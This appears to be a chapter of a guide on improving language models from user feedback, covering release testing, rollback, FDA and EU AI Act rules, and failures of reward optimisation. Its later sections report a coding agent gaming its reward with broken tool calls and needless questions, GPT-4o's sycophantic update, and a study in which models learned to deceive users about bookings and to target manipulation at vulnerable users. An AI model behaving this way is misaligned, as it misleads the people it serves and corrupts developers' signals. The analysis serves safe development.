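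The developer can choose one main measure in advance and require stronger evidence. Dividing the 5% false alarm rate by 33 gives a threshold of 0.15%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 33 tests below 5%. In the acceptance example, the stricter threshold roughly doubles the number of users needed, to 68,000 in each group.

A developer who reports only significant results tends to overstate even real gains. With 33,000 users in each group, a difference must reach about 0.7 points to be significant. If the true gain is half a point, every significant result that favours the new version overstates it by at least 40%. Repeating the test with new users gives a fairer estimate.

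A developer can approve a version that is slightly worse than the last, and these small losses can add up. Suppose version 7 answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly and version 8 answers 79%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so version 8 passes. If the next nine versions each score one point lower than the one before, they pass too, and the score falls to 70%.

Meta's characters declined in this way on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Version 8 scored 70.0%, and the next six scored 69.8%, 69.0%, 66.6%, 59.2%, 62.6% and 55.8%. The early losses were small enough to dismiss easily, but two of the later ones were large. Versions 8 and 14 both scored 76.2% on HumanEval, another coding test, so the model may have lost something specific to MBPP rather than its general ability to program. Meta was training for conversation and may have considered the loss acceptable,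 but a developer should make that choice deliberately.

The simplest remedy is to compare each candidate with an old version as well as the current one. The shop could require version 17 to score within two points of version 7 on refunds, even if each version in between lost only a little. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but changes that help individually can do harm together, so the shop should also test the finished model after combining several changes.

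A long-term holdout group allows the same comparison with real users. The shop could keep 2% of its customers on version 7 for six months while everyone else moves to versions 8, 9 and 10. The difference between the groups at the end measures the combined effect of all three releases.

Combining the results of short tests is an unreliable way to measure improvement over many versions. Multiplying the changes that Meta measured for versions 8 to 15 suggests that breadth rose by 21% and depth by 74% in total, but this assumes that every gain lasted. Some users may chat more in the first week just because the characters have changed. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't directly compare version 15 with version 7, and it notes that model updates weren't the only cause of the product's overall growth.

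A holdout requires the shop to keep running the old model and leaves some customers with worse answers for months. The shop must still give those customers current refund rules and urgent safety fixes. These updates slightly change the old version during the comparison, but withholding them would be worse.

### Undoing a release

Some faults are too rare for any test before release to catch reliably. If version 8 reveals a customer's address in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 500 conversations has only a 5% chance of including a case. With 30,000 conversations the chance is 95%, provided that a person or a program is checking for it. This is a good reason to increase the share of users who get the new version in steps, with a pause after each one.

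OpenAI's April 2025 update shows how long a rollback can take. The release started on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Users had the faulty model for roughly four days.

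The shop can save time by keeping version 7 loaded on spare servers and agreeing in advance what will trigger a rollback. For example, it could restore version 7 automatically if the share of customers asking for a human agent rises by half, and let the engineer on duty order a rollback for any other reason.

In a feedback loop, the cause of a fault remains after the shop restores the old model. The reward model that favored version 8's faults is still in place, and the logs still contain customers' reactions to version 8's answers. Before starting the next round, the shop needs to find out what went wrong, correct the reward, and set aside or relabel the affected data. Otherwise it may train the same faults into version 9. The fault can also spread quickly. A loop that takes five hours per round produces 14 more versions in three days, and they may all inherit the fault if each continues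 from the last.

### Legal limits on models that keep changing

Most chatbot developers can choose their own release tests, but a regulator reviews medical devices before they go on sale. A retrained model may no longer be the product the regulator reviewed, and a fresh review for every version would make frequent updates impractical. US and EU rules both let the maker avoid some of these reviews by describing future changes in advance.

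In the United States, this description is called a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that it cover the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Suppose a company sells a model that finds fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it every three months. Its plan could limit the new data to the same types of scanner, set a minimum accuracy on a held-out set, and explain how the company would notice if the model became worse at reading children's X-rays. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

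The FDA published a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and finalised it on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI, which includes systems for hiring and education and some AI in products such as medical devices. These systems need a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. According to the Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new software architecture may require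 reassessment, and any change in the system's purpose requires it.

The exemption covers planned changes in performance as well as in the algorithm. This is awkward for a feedback loop because the developer can't know in advance what the model will learn from people's judgments. A workable plan would probably have to set limits instead, such as which data the loop may use and how accurate each version must be for each group of people.

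CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, gives two examples of how hard it is to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. In one, a retailer routinely retrains its hiring system on the past year's applications. The new data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. The answer depends largely on which changes the original assessment covered, so providers can avoid later work by defining its scope broadly.

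In the other example, a hospital's system for predicting surgical risk gets an update that its change plan already covers, and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those risk scores to decide how readily to sound an alarm after surgery. The second system may now perform worse although nobody has changed it, and testing only the updated system would not reveal this.

Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring system might unfairly reject older applicants and then learn from the records of people the company hired, who are mostly young. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets these developers use sensitive personal data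 to find and correct bias if no other data will do. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards.

Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. This monitoring is "key" to dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning, according to a recital on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation.

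The 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

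Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives an earlier date, 2 August 2026, for monitoring and incident reporting on AI in regulated products. But the rules that classify those products as high-risk don't apply until 2028, so the duties will probably have little effect before then.

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring model can therefore stay exempt if its maker freezes it in November 2027, but it may eventually lose its exemption if the maker keeps improving it. Routine retraining probably isn't a significant design change, but replacing the underlying model might be. In June 2026, according to CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

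The high-risk rules don't cover the shop's assistant, because answering questions about refunds isn't a high-risk use. Most general-purpose chatbots aren't covered either, unless someone adapts them for a purpose such as screening job applicants. CERRE points out that such chatbots generally have no original conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare an update with.

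## What goes wrong when a model is trained on what people reward?

A new version of a model can pass its tests and still get worse in ways that training rewards. Training raises a score that the developer calculates from people's reactions, and that score never quite matches what people want or what is good for them. Some of the resulting faults are obvious in the logs, but others look like improvements because users approve of them.

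### Avoiding a bad score

Cursor's coding agent Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One was to make broken tool calls, which Cursor at first discarded instead of scoring. Suppose a completed task earns 1 and a failed one −1. If Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time, a real attempt earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Other outputs become more likely instead, including broken calls, which carry no penalty. Once Cursor counted broken calls as failures, each one earned −1, so a real attempt always scored at least as well.

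The other involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a reply that only asked a question contained no code to penalise. With the same numbers, asking scores 0 and beats editing whenever the chance of success is below 50%. (Cursor deliberately uses similar arithmetic in its Tab model to hold back weak suggestions.) Composer should sometimes ask, since some requests are ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer edited code less and less often. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward to stop the decline, though they haven't published the formula. One option would be to subtract 0.2 for each question, which would make editing the better choice whenever its chance of success was above 40%.

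Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training than in a simulation, but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each exploit effectively alerts developers to a bug.

Composer's exploits only partly support this argument. Cursor noticed the missing edits through its monitoring, and doesn't say that users' complaints exposed either problem. Users surely disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor's data rule discarded their reactions. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which an exploit puts in doubt. And users can object only to problems they notice, so although they will notice an edit that never arrives, they may miss a security flaw in one that does. Developers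 can check for such hidden faults in a simulation, where the model's mistakes harm nobody, so they have good reason to use simulations as well as real users' feedback.

### When the reward model and the users disagree

The reward model was at fault in Meta's version 12. On prompts from public users, it scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had typically won 50% to 65% of the time. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%.

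*CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to overoptimisation. Training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and had overfitted it to the user conversations that the reward model was built from. Version 12 also used too many emojis, but they probably weren't the whole problem. Emoji use had already jumped in version 11, and that version still raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

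*CharacterFlywheel* reports that after version 12, Meta adopted a second safeguard besides the 65% limit on the reward model's win rate. It now treats a large gap between the results on user and internal prompts as a warning. This gap seems more informative than the limit, which is based largely on one bad release. Internal testers write different prompts from the public, so some difference in results is normal, but a real improvement shouldn't turn a clear win on one set into a loss on the other. Meta could also see the gap before anyone outside the company used the new version.

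### The update that users liked

The problem with OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update was harder to catch because users reacted well to it. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and put the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety into A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

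The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that its testers were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI based its decision on the favourable numbers. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

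HH reached all users on 25 April, and complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. Besides promising the changes to its release tests, the company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

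The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, but GG was one of the last couple of updates, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The cause of the flattery is less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Retraining the same model without the new reward and comparing the two would settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published that experiment.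 The new reward can't be the only source of the flattery, because GG came before it and was already sycophantic.

User approval influenced the update twice, as a reward in training and as one factor in OpenAI's choice among the finished candidates. Even if no candidate had been trained on thumbs ratings, picking the one users liked best would have favoured a more flattering model. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a model can have good ratings and return rates even when its own developer considers it unacceptable, but weaker evidence about which part of the training was at fault.

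### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

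People who got the flattering replies rated their quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted the source more, and were more inclined to ask it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of flattered participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

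Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so asking users whether an answer was honest wouldn't reliably reveal flattery. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

However, the live chats used GPT-4o with instructions to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People may prefer flattery to condemnation without preferring it to tactful, balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions, and didn't train a model on the ratings.

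Ratings from real users show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, used an AI system to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that didn't reflect the user's values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations examined. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than average.

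Some people asked Claude for complete romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, and appeared to send them word for word. Some users who sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the message was ready wouldn't reflect that regret.

Sharma and colleagues measured potential for harm, and mostly couldn't see what happened after a chat. Users who want someone else to decide for them may also give high ratings whatever the answer. But on artificial prompts, a reward model that Anthropic had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering response, so a training loop can have this fault even if it uses no ratings from its users.

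### Learning whom to manipulate

Flattery works on most people, but a model can also learn to treat different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a complete feedback loop with simulated users. In each round, the latest version of a small Llama model talked to the users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single replies marked good or bad. They built four situations in which users would reward bad behaviour:

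| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had worked, when a hidden error had stopped it | To lie, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | Advice that led them to try it, since they then enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
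| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the background didn't directly describe the users as gullible.

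A simple example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users approve of 50% of sensible replies and 90% of harmful ones, while everyone else approves of 70% and 10%. Sensible replies for all earn 69.6% approval, and harmful replies for all earn 11.6%. The best policy is to give harmful replies only to the vulnerable users, which earns

$$0.98 \times 70\% + 0.02 \times 90\% = 70.4\%$$

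In an A/B test, this would look like a small, 0.8-point improvement. The other 98% of users would see no change, so there might never be a public outcry like the one that exposed HH in two days.

The researchers designed these users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what happens when a model is trained on such users, but not how common they are. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that some real users do reward harmful answers. The booking problem can arise with ordinary users, because they can't mark down an error they can't see. Kongsilp's later simulation of customer service had the same result, though nobody set out to produce deception. Most of the attempts that its judge accepted were failures for which the customer had said thank you.

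### Is engagement a good target?

Ratings record people's reactions at one moment, so many companies also track whether people keep using the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return each day, week or month, reasoning that they come back to things they find useful. The company says it doesn't judge success by clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product often means the product worked.

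Meta's case is different because its characters are for entertainment and companionship, and an A/B test can at least measure what people do. *CharacterFlywheel* also reports that quality didn't have to suffer. Over 15 versions, unnecessary refusals on user prompts fell from more than 20% to under 5%, and the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. But Meta measured these faults and worked on them directly, so the improvements don't show that pursuing engagement by itself produces good behaviour.

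Critics reply that people also return to things that are bad for them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 ChatGPT users, the people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more.

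The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people came back every day for hours, so frequent use isn't always a good sign. We can't tell from these cases how often a chatbot causes a crisis.

Commercial pressure makes it harder for companies to resist training models for what users reward. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking more, but some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", writing that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI trained any model to bring people back, but a company with such a goal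 may struggle to reject a version that users return to more often, as the case of HH showed. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, since flattery attracts users, and call for outside regulation.

Engagement and approval can also conflict. The Meta model that learned to get hearts by saying goodbye ended conversations that might have continued. Han and colleagues suspected that this pleased users in the short term but reduced longer-term use.

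Engagement is probably more useful as a warning sign than as a target. When depth fell after version 12, Meta had good reason to investigate. A rise is harder to interpret, because a helpful model and one that fosters dependence can both produce it.

### How a loop changes its own evidence

A feedback loop also affects who gives feedback in the next round. Suppose 600 of the online shop's 1,000 customers like flattery, and approve of 80% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones. The other 400 approve of 40% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones. Overall, customers approve of 64% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones, so the shop trains its assistant to flatter. Half of the 400 then stop using it. The remaining customers approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones. The gap has grown from 4 points to 10, which gives the shop more reason to train for flattery even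 though no customer has changed their mind.

An A/B test accounts for users who leave only if they leave while it is running. Even Meta's breadth measure, which counts people who stop chatting during the test week, misses those who gave up on the product before the test began. The shop could ask a random sample of former users why they left, since logs of current conversations can't show this.

The people who react are also a skewed sample of those who stay. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in chats about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. After Meta trained on hearts, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A model trained this way learns mostly from emotional conversations, but what it learns can affect its responses in any conversation, including one with someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

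Users also adapt to the model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A warmer model may encourage this, and users may then reward warmth more strongly in these personal conversations. OpenAI didn't test whether the model's tone caused the change.

Sharma and colleagues faced the same difficulty. In ratings data from late 2024 to late 2025, potentially disempowering conversations became more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. A developer could separate some of these explanations by running old and new versions of a model on the same stored prompts. To find out whether a new version changes what people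 ask for, the developer would need to randomly assign users to different versions and keep them there for months.

### Which remedies help?

Waiting longer before scoring an answer helps if the later outcome is a fact about the task, such as whether a refund arrived on the promised day. It helps less if the outcome is another sign that people liked the answer. HH did well on daily return as well as on immediate preference, so rewarding return would probably have made the problem worse. Long-term signals are also hard to learn from. Han and colleagues found retention much harder to predict than hearts, since whether someone comes back next week may have little to do with any one reply.

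Williams and colleagues point out that rewarding a model over longer periods could make manipulation more effective, because the model could gain from changing users' views now and getting their approval later. They tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain the changes or report results.

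Adding rewards for safety or accuracy can limit what a model does to win approval, but the effect depends on how the rewards are weighted. In Han and colleagues' experiment, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Adding hearts at 0.3 reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%, even though its own weight stayed at 0.7. OpenAI described something similar when it said that its changes had weakened the main reward.

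Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness, but they left this for future work. If a developer mixes the two rewards, a useless reply can still score well by being charming enough. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, but only if the score is reliable, and Sharma and colleagues' results show that such a score can also reward pleasing replies over useful ones.

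Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking situation, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). The filter could remove only what it detected, so the model still trained on the borderline cases that got through.

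The researchers also mixed in standard safety data, including Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems barely declined. The model did score better on safety tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

A sycophancy test with the power to block a release might have stopped HH, whose flattery was obvious to many users. But general tests can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable. The resulting model was harmful, but it did no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. They recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, where the harmful behaviour is most likely to appear.

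GPT-5 shows that a developer can reduce the problem. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A release test for such patterns would need to include long conversations as well as single questions.

The shop could start by testing how the assistant responds to customers who are wrong. The test could include a customer who insists that refunds take three days, one who says they trust the assistant completely, and one who doesn't know that their replacement order has failed. A program would check the assistant's answers against the shop's records to see whether it told each customer the truth. If version 8 did worse than version 7, the shop would hold it back, no matter how many thumbs-up it had received.
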